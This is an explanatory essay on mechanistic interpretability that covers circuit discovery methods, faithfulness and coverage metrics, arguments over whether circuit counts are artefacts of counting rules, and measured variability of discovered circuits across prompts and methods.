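# What circuit counts and coverage percentages in interpretability research tell us about a model

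## Circuits, how they are found, and the figures reported about them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers usually study one behaviour at a time, such as how a language model picks a pronoun or continues a phrase it has already seen. They look for the small part of the network that produces the behaviour, called a circuit. Researchers or auditors then report how many circuits they found in a model, or what share of its behaviour those circuits explain, and people who have never looked inside a network have to decide how much to rely on these figures. That depends on what a circuit is and how researchers find one.

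### A transformer drawn as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, its logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Between input and output the model keeps a running list of numbers for each position in the text, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this stream and adds something to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at a single position. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the work of one layer as a plain sum:

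new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Since each part only adds to the stream, a later part can read what any earlier part wrote, even many layers back. One can therefore draw the model as a graph, with the parts as nodes and an edge from each part to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model still used in much of this research. The model has only 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer. The edge count is so high partly because each head has three separate inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. If each head is drawn with a single input instead, the same model has 11,611 edges.

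A circuit is a part of this graph, made up of components and the connections between them, that produces, or is claimed to produce, a given behaviour. The components can be attention heads, MLP layers, single neurons or learned features. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to something a person can name, such as "animal" or "has four legs". Rai and colleagues note that researchers have defined circuits at different levels of detail. One of the simplest, the induction circuit, consists of two attention heads. Suppose "urs" followed "D" earlier in a text, and the text now reaches "D" again. One head has already marked "urs" as the token that came after "D", and the other finds that mark and raises the score of "urs".

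### Ablation and patching on one prompt

Ablation removes a component's contribution from a running model by replacing its output with zero, its average output over many inputs, or its output on another input. The last method is a form of patching, which means copying a value from one run of the model into another.

The standard exercise is indirect object identification: the model has to name the person who receives something. It goes like this.

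1. Run the clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is "John". Record the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary"; say it is 3.5.
2. Run a corrupted twin in which John does the giving, so that the right answer becomes "Mary". Save the output of every component. The same difference is now about −3.5.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the output saved from the twin. Everything downstream of that head computes as usual.
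4. Measure the difference again. If it has dropped to 1.5, the head was carrying information about which name occurs twice. If it is still 3.5, the model got by without that information from this head.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, use the same pair of sentences with the roles swapped. The numbers above are made up, but 3.5 is close to the average difference of 3.56 that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured in GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences of this kind. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, made this task famous.

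Researchers can also patch a single edge, so that one later component receives the corrupted value while the rest receive the clean one. Wang and colleagues used a version of this technique, working backwards from the output, to find a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. On the prompt above, some heads would detect, roughly speaking, that "Mary" has occurred before, and others would use this to steer attention away from "Mary". A last group, the name movers, would then copy the remaining name, "John", to the output. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads, but Wang and colleagues reported 1.1% because they counted each head separately at each position in the sentence.

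The value used to overwrite a component's output affects the results. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's usual output. They instead used the average output over sentences with three unrelated names. This average keeps information that is constant across those sentences, such as the fact that a name appears in a certain position, and removes information that varies, such as which name it is. Patching from a twin prompt has a similar effect. It preserves anything the two prompts share, so the experiment can only detect components that respond to the difference between them.

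Ablation can also make a component look dispensable when it matters a good deal in normal operation. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been doing this job before took it over.

### Faithfulness

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, rather than a single part of the model, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. This measure is called faithfulness. The logit difference for Wang and colleagues' circuit was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which they report as 87% of the model's performance.

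Hanna and colleagues calculate the score differently. Let b be the full model's result on the clean prompts, b′ its result on the corrupted ones, and m the result of the circuit. Then

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the full model, and 0 if it does no better than the full model on corrupted input. In the invented example, b = 3.5 and b′ = −3.5. If the circuit alone reaches 2.8, the formula gives 6.3 / 7, or 90%. Dividing 2.8 by 3.5, as Wang and colleagues do, gives 80%. Both percentages describe the same run of the same circuit, and a reader who sees only one of them can't tell which calculation produced it.

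### How automated discovery works

Finding circuits by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual process in three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it, and a metric. They then decide how detailed the graph should be. Finally, they patch repeatedly to remove the parts of the graph that the behaviour does not need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third step.

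ACDC begins at the output and works back towards the input. At each component it takes the incoming edges one by one, replaces the value on the edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and checks how far the model's predictions move. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If G is the full model, H what remains of the graph so far, and H′ the same graph without the edge under test, the edge goes for good when

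D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher τ leaves a smaller circuit. On a task where GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Conmy and colleagues report that the methods they compared were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts, and that in one case the order in which ACDC visited the edges affected the result. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

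It also takes a lot of compute, since every edge needs its own run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges from just two forward runs and one backward run. For each edge, it multiplies the change in the value (corrupted minus clean) by the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's error would respond to a small change at that point. The estimates are rough. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a modest correlation with real patching on one task (R² of about 0.27). Even so, Syed, Rager and Conmy found in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) that EAP identified circuits better than ACDC did. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this to EAP only needing to get the ranking of the edges about right.

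EAP does have a known blind spot. Someone standing on flat ground a few steps from a cliff would measure a slope of zero, and in the same way the gradient at the clean prompt can be close to zero for an edge that matters a great deal. EAP-IG, the variant that Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over several points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one. Five points were enough in practice. What follows is the full routine behind many of the circuits in recent papers:

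- score every edge;
- build a circuit of a chosen size from edges with large scores;
- drop components that no longer connect to both input and output;
- ablate everything else and measure faithfulness.

Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges (325 to 650 in GPT-2 small) that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. Tigges and colleagues took the smallest circuit that reached 80%, searching up to 5% of the edges. These settings are sensible, but others could have been chosen. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that the result of such a search depends on the threshold, the metric, the direction of patching and the data, yet researchers typically report the circuit as one fixed object.

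*Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP and EAP-IG both need a corrupted prompt that matches the clean one. The match is obvious for "Mary gave a drink to" but much less obvious for a request for legal advice. This requirement also limits any claim to have explained a model's behaviour in general.

### Attribution graphs

Each circuit above describes how a model performs a task, and researchers test it on a set of similar prompts. An attribution graph describes what the model does on one prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls the two approaches task-level and query-level circuit discovery.

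The method comes from *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They first train a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Replacing the MLP layers with this network produces a replacement model, which is easier to read than the original but is an imperfect copy. For an 18-layer test model, the best version gave the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts that excluded easy cases. For any single prompt, the researchers then add correction terms to make the outputs match exactly, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The nodes of the resulting graph are active features, input tokens, correction terms and candidate outputs. The edges show how strongly one node contributes directly to another on that prompt.

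Such a graph is far too big to read, so researchers prune it as well. With the default settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

The graph differs from the task-level circuits in two ways that matter when comparing numbers. First, it describes the replacement model, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms. They check by changing features and seeing whether the original model responds as the graph predicts, which it mostly does. Second, because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. This is a serious gap on the John and Mary prompt, because the graph would largely omit the step that steers attention away from "Mary",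 which is central to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found.

Graphs of this kind are now easy to produce in large numbers. Anthropic has released tools that researchers can use to generate their own for small open models such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

### Three figures that are easy to confuse

A circuit count can be the number of different circuits that all pass the test for a single behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, found by exhaustively searching a tiny network that computes the logical function XOR. A high count of this kind is a problem for anyone looking for a single explanation of the behaviour.

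Some estimates concern how many circuits a whole model contains, across everything it does. A high number can be taken to mean that the model is rich or that much work remains. The best-known figure comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Writing about plans to automate the search for circuits, he says that "we expect there are millions within a model". He gives no calculation for this and no counting rule, meaning the choices that fix what counts as one circuit and when two circuits are the same. He says researchers had so far found only a small number, by hand. The essay also reports that over 30 million features were found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Amodei does not say whether he extrapolated the millions of circuits from these figures.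 His estimate is reasonable as an informed guess about the scale of the job, but it should not be used as the denominator in any calculation.

Coverage is the share of a stated list of prompts, behaviours or components that counts as explained. Anthropic's researchers, for example, have said that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Coverage is easy to confuse with faithfulness, since both are percentages and both get described as "how much we explain". The 87% reported by Wang and colleagues is the share of one behaviour's strength that one circuit preserves, not the share of GPT-2 small's behaviour or of the test sentences that the circuit explains. Barez and colleagues define behavioural coverage as the fraction of prompts on which overwriting the components changes the metric by at least some minimum amount, which researchers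 also have to choose.

### An invented audit

Reports tend to give these figures together in a sentence or two, with the settings in an appendix, if at all. In an invented example, a company commissions an audit of its language model. The auditor lists 500 behaviours, runs an automated search, and reports 120 circuits that explain 360 of the behaviours, a coverage of 72%.

The 72% is calculated correctly, since 360 of the 500 behaviours were explained and 140 were not. The 120 circuits average three explained behaviours each, so either some circuits serve several behaviours or the auditor merged circuits that looked alike. The 120 is a count for the whole list, and it doesn't show how many other circuits would have passed for any one behaviour or how many the model contains. The coverage figure counts each behaviour only as explained or not explained. If the auditor's pass mark was 80% faithfulness,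 a behaviour whose circuit reached 81% adds as much to the coverage as one whose circuit reached 99%.

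## The arguments that the figures are artefacts and the arguments that they carry information

One reader could argue that the invented audit's count of 120 circuits is an artefact of the auditor's settings, because other settings would have produced a different number. Another could argue that the count must reflect something in the company's model, because it came from experiments on that model. Nobody seems to have set out the dispute in quite these terms, so both arguments here are reconstructions from researchers' general claims about circuits. Philosophers discussed some of the same questions long before neural networks existed.

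### The artefact argument

1. Anyone who counts circuits needs a rule for what is one circuit.
2. Nothing in the network settles which rule to use.
3. Different reasonable rules give very different counts for the same network.
4. Therefore the count describes the rule and not the network.

The logician Gottlob Frege argued in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) that counting needs a rule. In his example, reprinted in the philosopher Brandom's *Passages from Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik*, he hands someone a pile of playing cards and asks for its number. The person can't start, because they don't know whether to count cards, complete packs, or honour cards in skat. Frege concluded that a statement of number is about a concept, such as "moon of Jupiter", and that a pile has no number of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* gives the usual short version, in which the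 same thing is one deck or fifty-two cards. A course handout, *Handout for Week 3* (2025), adds 4 suits and 208 corners, and all four counts are correct.

"Circuit" is a harder concept to count with than "card". *Isolation and Non-Arbitrary Division* (Koslicki 1997) examines two conditions that Frege thought a concept must meet to have a finite number. The concept must mark off each thing that falls under it, and it must not allow those things to be divided arbitrarily into more things of the same kind. "Letter in the word 'three'" meets both conditions, since no part of the "t" is itself a letter in that word. "Red" fails, because a red thing can be divided in many ways into pieces that are also red.

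The definition of a circuit in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* nearly fails in the same way, because the count it gives is finite but too large to be worth reporting. It covers any part of the network's graph with at least one path from an input to an output, so removing a few edges from a large circuit usually leaves another circuit. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and therefore 2^32,491 possible subsets of edges, a number with nearly 9,800 digits. At least half of those subsets are circuits, because one of the edges runs directly from input to output.

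Researchers therefore add conditions. They might count only circuits that reach 80% faithfulness and would fall below 80% if any part were removed. No part of a counted circuit is then itself a counted circuit, so Frege's second condition holds. But the researchers chose the 80% threshold. A 90% threshold would produce a different list, and nothing in the network's weights is a reason to prefer one threshold to the other.

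Circuits can also share components or contain one another. Koslicki points out that overlapping things can still be counted, as with conjoined twins who share a liver but are still two people. But overlap does increase the number of defensible answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher David Wiggins on the Pope's crown, which is made of crowns, so there is no definite answer to how many crowns the Pope is wearing. Similarly, if a circuit for naming the recipient of a drink contains an induction circuit, a researcher could report one circuit or two.

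There is also evidence for the premise that reasonable counting rules give different counts. The tiny XOR network has 85 perfect circuits, but over 45,000 explanations if one counts every consistent way of labelling those circuits' parts as logic gates.

All three premises therefore look sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Frege answered a similar argument by George Berkeley, who wrote that number is "entirely the creature of the mind" because it changes with the unit, and the unit changes with how people group things. Frege agreed that people choose the unit but denied that this makes number subjective. He argued that the North Sea is objective even though people choose arbitrarily which part of the Earth's water to call by that name. A botanist who reports how many petals a flower has is stating a fact, just as much as one who reports their colour.

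A circuit count depends on two things, the rule and the network. Changing the rule while keeping the network the same shows that the rule matters. To show that the network *doesn't* matter, someone would have to keep the rule, change the network, and find that the count stays where it was. With invented numbers for two models, the possibilities look like this:

| Case | Rule 1, model A | Rule 1, model B | Rule 2, model A | Rule 2, model B |
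|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rule matters | 120 | 120 | 900 | 900 |
| Both matter, and the order holds | 120 | 60 | 900 | 400 |
| Both matter, and the order flips | 120 | 60 | 300 | 700 |

The counts change with the rule in every row, which fits the premises of the artefact argument. But its conclusion, that the figures are artefacts, is true only when the counts depend on the rule alone.

The premises support a weaker claim, that no figure is *the* number of circuits in a model. A count published without its counting rule is also close to useless. Frege complained that if everyone could understand the word "one" however they pleased, the same sentence about one would have no common content. Similarly, if two laboratories each report "120 circuits" without disclosing their rules, readers can't tell whether the two figures count the same thing.

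A better version of the artefact argument is that cards exist before anyone counts them, whereas the circuits on an auditor's list are the product of a search. A search involves choices that a published rule may not mention, such as the order in which ACDC visits the edges. If these choices change the count a lot, then the published rule isn't enough to determine it. Only experiments can show how much they change it.

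### The signal argument

1. Researchers test circuits by changing the network and measuring the output, so a circuit that passes has a demonstrated connection to the behaviour.
2. Some circuits turn up again in other training runs and other models.
3. Under a fixed rule, the count differs between models and changes during training.
4. Therefore a count under a fixed rule carries information about the network, and can rank models or track training.

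The premise about testing is fair, but it supports the individual circuits, not the count. All 120 circuits on a list could pass their tests even if ten of them were slightly different versions of the same mechanism.

Tigges and colleagues claim in their paper's title that circuit analyses are consistent across training and scale. If one circuit out of a count of 120 recurs in five models, that is good evidence about that circuit but no evidence about the other 119. The evidence is also weaker than it looks if the same search method found the circuit each time, because a biased method will repeat its bias.

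There is some direct evidence that circuit counts depend on the network as well as the counting rule. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the median number of circuit explanations under one fixed rule rose from 38 to 910,000 as the two middle layers grew from two neurons each to five. The rule alone can't explain that increase, but a wider network has more parts to combine, so the count could simply reflect width. A second experiment, which kept the middle layers at three neurons each and trained networks on more tasks at once, provides stronger evidence. The number of explanations fell as the number of tasks increased, up to four, which width can't explain.

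Those who argue that the figures carry information still have to show that a ranking of models survives a change to another reasonable counting rule. Suppose one pile holds a full pack of 52 cards, and another holds two short packs of 20 cards each. The second pile has more packs and the first has more cards, so we can't say which pile has more until we specify whether we are counting packs or cards. Similarly, if model A has more circuits when researchers build them from attention heads, and model B has more when they build them from features, neither model simply has more circuits.

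*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also uses a second counting method, which starts from candidate algorithms and looks for places in the network that might implement them. Like the first count, this one rose with network width, from a median of 8 to 3,700, and fell with more tasks. The two methods gave very different totals, but it is somewhat encouraging that they showed the same trends. This is still thin support for ranking two commercial language models, because the networks in the study have only about a dozen neurons.

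It is fair to expect a ranking to hold under rules that researchers already use and that they chose before they saw the results, but not under every possible rule. Anyone can reverse a ranking with an odd enough rule, such as counting only circuits that pass through one particular head.

### A measurement relative to a protocol

The middle position takes something from both arguments:

1. A count depends on both the rule and the network.
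2. When two counts share a rule, the difference between them comes from the networks, apart from chance variation in the search.
3. No single rule has the best claim to be the correct one.
4. Therefore people can compare counts made under the same protocol, but no count is a total.

The protocol is the counting rule plus everything else needed to repeat the count, such as the prompts, the metric and the ablation method.

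Unemployment figures depend on definitions in much the same way. A statistical office has to decide whether someone who has given up looking for work counts as unemployed, and two countries that decide differently will publish different rates. Economists still learn a lot when the rate under one definition rises from 4% to 7%, even though there is no unemployment rate without a definition.

On this view, the company in the invented audit could repeat it next year with the same 500 behaviours and settings. A rise from 120 circuits to 180 would be worth investigating if repeat runs showed that chance changes the count by only a few. But the company couldn't subtract 120 from Amodei's "millions" to work out how many circuits are left.

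The argument is weakest in assuming that two counts can share a rule. A rule that limits circuits to 5% of the edges allows about 1,600 edges in GPT-2 small and far more in a larger model. A rule that allows 1,600 edges in every model would limit circuits in the larger one to a much smaller share of its graph. Either could be called "the same rule". Comparisons are safest between versions of one model, for instance at different points in its training, because the graph is then identical.

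### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Both sides have so far assumed that a circuit which passes the test explains the behaviour. Non-identifiability puts this in doubt, because it means that several incompatible explanations pass equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts two explanations as incompatible if they answer the same question and simplify the network in the same way, yet give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations that answer different questions or simplify the network in different ways can coexist. Most of the explanations of the XOR network are incompatible by this definition.

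The same paper discusses the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling the model's behaviour. It gives the example of a dispute over patching that was partly about what an explanation is for. Makelov and colleagues had warned that some interventions can activate dormant pathways and so produce an explanation that misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanations from their own method could still be used to predict and control the behaviour.

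The paper cites the philosopher Bas van Fraassen for this pragmatic stance, although his own theory is mainly about questions. According to AcaWiki's *The pragmatic theory of explanation*, he held that the answer to a why-question depends on its topic, the alternatives the questioner has in mind, and what counts as relevant. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* quotes one of his examples, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The answer depends on whether the questioner wants to know why Adam ate it rather than throwing it away, or rather than doing something else. A story from van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, can illustrate how relevance varies. A man explains that he built his tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year. An engineer who asked about the height would probably have wanted a different answer.

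In circuit research, the corrupted prompt sets the alternative. Researchers who patch from a copy of the prompt with the names swapped are asking why the model said "John" *rather than "Mary"*. Those who patch from an unrelated sentence are asking something broader, perhaps why the model gave a name at all. Circuits found in these two ways may seem to conflict when they answer different questions. This distinction resolves some apparent conflicts, but not those in the XOR network, where the researchers kept the question the same.

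Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued against van Fraassen that anything can explain anything unless something restricts what counts as relevant. But such a restriction would give explanations an objective merit beyond fitting the observations, which van Fraassen did not want to concede. A pragmatist about circuits faces a similar choice. The complete network predicts its own behaviour perfectly, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of itself. So the pragmatist has to add requirements, such as small size or success on new prompts, and justify them.

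Even if the pragmatic reply works, it supports the coverage figure much more than the circuit count. Coverage needs only one working circuit per behaviour, so the audit's 360 explained behaviours stay explained however many rival circuits exist. But the circuit count of 120 depends on which of the rivals the search happened to return.

The reply is weaker when applied to safety claims. Suppose an auditor finds two circuits, P and Q, that both match the model on 1,000 prompts asking for help with a cyberattack, all of which the model refuses. On some other kind of prompt, P predicts that the model will refuse and Q predicts that it will help. Which circuit the auditor reports doesn't matter for the 1,000 prompts, but it matters a great deal for a claim that the model will keep refusing. The pragmatist can answer that predicting new cases is a practical goal too, so the auditor should test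 the other kind of prompt. The auditor should, but safety claims often concern prompts that nobody thought of testing.

Finding one circuit that produces a behaviour also does not show that no other circuit can. This matters for control, because a company that ablates a circuit to remove a dangerous behaviour needs to know that the model cannot produce it another way. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small, for example, had backups that could do the same job.

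Stricter tests might reduce the number of competing explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers choosing the smallest circuit, but size didn't single out one explanation in its experiments, and its authors question whether one extra node is enough reason to reject another explanation. They see more promise in requiring a causal justification for leaving components out, or in checking each explanation against several criteria. They concede that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

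They also say that some ties may be unbreakable. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict identical experimental results, so no experiment can choose between them. P and Q, by contrast, disagree on some prompts, so a test could separate them. Ties of this second kind are the dangerous ones for a safety auditor, who may not know which test to run. An unbreakable tie would be harmless, because both explanations would make the same prediction in every situation.

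### What each position predicts

Getting the same count twice is weak evidence that the count carries information about the model, since a flawed method can also give the same result every time. Other checks are better at distinguishing information from artefacts. A transfer test checks whether a circuit found under one condition still works on inputs from another. A control might repeat the whole search on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

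| Check | If the figures are artefacts | If they carry information about the model | If they are relative to a protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The count may be stable under one rule, but totals and rankings both change under another | The same circuits return, and rankings hold under other reasonable rules | The count is stable within a measurable margin under one protocol; totals change under another, and rankings may |
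| Transfer tests | Circuits listed as different often work in each other's place | Circuits listed as different mostly fail on each other's inputs | Some circuits transfer, and merging them gives a new count under a new rule |
| Controls | A network with random weights gives about the same figure | A network with random weights gives a much lower figure | The gap between the two networks tells more than either figure alone |
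| New behaviour | The figure doesn't help to predict it | Better figures go with better predictions, even for behaviours off the list | The figure helps only where the new behaviour resembles the list |

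## Finding out what was counted and whether a second run gives the same number

The count of 120 circuits in the invented audit depends on at least six choices that the auditor made:

1. the type of component that makes up a circuit;
2. the ablation method;
3. the discovery method;
4. the cut-offs, such as the size limit and the pass mark;
5. the prompts that stand for each behaviour;
6. the rule for treating two circuits as one.

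A report has to state all six, because changing any one of them can change the count.

### Component type

An MLP layer calculates a value for each of its neurons, then combines those values into a shorter list of numbers that it adds to the residual stream. Researchers can build circuits from the neurons, from the numbers in that list, or from learned features. They often get features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once.

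*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on subject-verb agreement. In this task, the model has to continue a phrase such as "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output numbers. Circuits made of features were somewhat smaller still when components were scored with integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG. With another scoring method, RelP, feature circuits were no longer smaller than neuron circuits, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. So when features give smaller circuits than neurons, the scoring method may be the reason.

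The type of component can affect the number of circuits as well as their size. Whoever trains an autoencoder chooses its dictionary size, which is the number of features it can learn. A larger dictionary can split one feature into several. For example, it might have separate features for plural people and plural objects where a smaller dictionary has a single feature for plural nouns. A search that used to return one agreement circuit might then return two, one for "teachers" and one for "tables", even though the language model hasn't changed. Arora and colleagues list splitting among the drawbacks of learned features, along with absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a more general feature should cover. Neurons avoid the splitting problem because a given model has a fixed number of them.

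### Ablation method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation methods in seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for the John and Mary task originally scored 87%. When Miller and colleagues retested it by ablating edges instead of whole heads, at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. When they ablated at every position in the sentence, the scores fell. An auditor with a pass mark of 80% might count this circuit or reject it, depending on the method.

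Miller and colleagues also explained why ACDC had seemed to do poorly on tiny transformers when it used activations from corrupted prompts. One of these transformers calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its edges matters only because it carries each character's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so patching in activations from another prompt preserves this information, and the circuit can leave out the edge. Replacing the activations with zeros removes the information, so the circuit has to include the edge.

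Conmy and colleagues had used the circuit needed under zero ablation as the correct answer. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit needed under patching, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly. Both circuits are correct, so researchers have to decide whether working out the position is part of the task. If they don't, their choice of ablation method will determine the answer.

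### Discovery method and cut-offs

Researchers often compare circuits from different searches using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 50 connections each and share 30, they contain 70 distinct connections in total, so their index is 30/70, or about 0.43. The index ranges from 0 for circuits that share no connections to 1 for identical circuits.

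A score of 0.43 is far above chance for circuits of this size, though it looks low given that each circuit contains 60% of the other. Two random sets of 50 edges from GPT-2 small would usually share none. Chance overlap matters more for large circuits. Two random sets that each contain a fifth of a model's edges would score about 0.11.

The index also penalises differences in size. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) ran seven versions of edge attribution patching on the John and Mary task in Llama-3.2-1B, and got circuits with between 5 and 448 edges. The largest scored only 0.016 against the most typical circuit, which had 7 edges. Since 7/448 is about 0.016, the large circuit must contain all 7 edges of the small one, and the low score comes entirely from the difference in size.

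In other cases the disagreement is real. In a version of the same model that Meta tuned to follow instructions, a circuit with 9 edges and one with 6 had an overlap score of 0.071, which means they shared only one edge. But in both versions of the model, the circuits for this task gave a different answer from the full model on more than half of the prompts. Circuits that fail this often are poor evidence about how much good circuits vary.

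Changing only the pruning thresholds can change a circuit a great deal. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) pruned attribution graphs for single prompts, using nine combinations of thresholds on each graph. The nine circuits from the same graph had an average overlap of only 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh combined strict thresholds for components with loose ones for connections, and the reverse, to make the circuits differ, so more ordinary choices would probably give higher overlaps.

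### When two circuits count as one

An auditor could merge any two circuits whose overlap is above a certain level. Suppose circuits A, B and C have 50 connections each. A shares 30 with B, and B shares 30 with C, but A and C share only 10.

| Pair | Shared | Total | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 70 | 0.43 |
| B and C | 30 | 70 | 0.43 |
| A and C | 10 | 90 | 0.11 |

If the auditor merges circuits with an overlap of 0.5 or above, there are three circuits. At a threshold of 0.4, A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. An auditor who merges the whole chain reports one circuit, and an auditor who requires every pair in a group to match reports two. So "we merged circuits with an overlap above 0.4" doesn't determine the count. The auditor could instead merge circuits that work in each other's place, but that would require further experiments.

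### Drawing the prompts again

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change when the prompts change. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were the John and Mary task, subject-verb agreement, and continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For the bootstrap, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrased the prompts for every task except subject-verb agreement.

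| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrase | 0.80 | 15% |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Overlap varied widely around the averages. Under the bootstrap, it was 0.33 for the instruction-tuned Llama on the year task and 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement. The 1.00 means very little, because those circuits had only one edge. Excluding that score lowers the bootstrap average to 0.50.

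Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing them did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust. But the two experiments probably differed in something besides the resampling, because on the John and Mary task, the bootstrap circuits in Llama-3.2-1B had an error of 66%, against 15% for circuits from new datasets. GPT-2 small on the same task is a fairer case, with an error of 11% and an overlap of 0.67.

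Some of this variation comes from the model and some from the method. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, and found that an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With the quick EAP estimates, the variation was often larger than the average. A better method can remove the variation that estimation adds, but an edge will still matter more on some prompts than on others.

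A cut-off then turns small differences in scores into different circuits. Suppose a search keeps the 50 highest-scoring edges. Thirty edges score high enough to be kept in every run, and the remaining 20 places go to a varying selection from 100 others with nearly equal scores. Two runs would share the 30 strong edges and, on average, 4 of the others. That is 34 shared edges out of the 66 found in at least one run, or 0.52, which is close to the bootstrap average.

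Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the part of the variation that comes from the method. EAP-IG multiplies its averaged gradient by the total change in the activation. This goes wrong when the activation changes most at a point where the output isn't responding to it. Here is a case adapted from their proof:

| Step | Rise in the activation | Gradient | Contribution |
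|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Whole path | 5/3 | 2/3 on average | 2/3 |

The true contribution is 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies 5/3 by 2/3 and gets about 1.1, so it would rank this edge above an edge whose true contribution is 1. CEAP, the method Wu and colleagues propose, multiplies the gradient at each step by the rise in that step, which gives the correct 2/3.

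CEAP and EAP-IG were both tested on four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of about 10,000 for each task, in two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, a family of open research models. Circuits found with CEAP overlapped from one set to another at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more, and were about as faithful.

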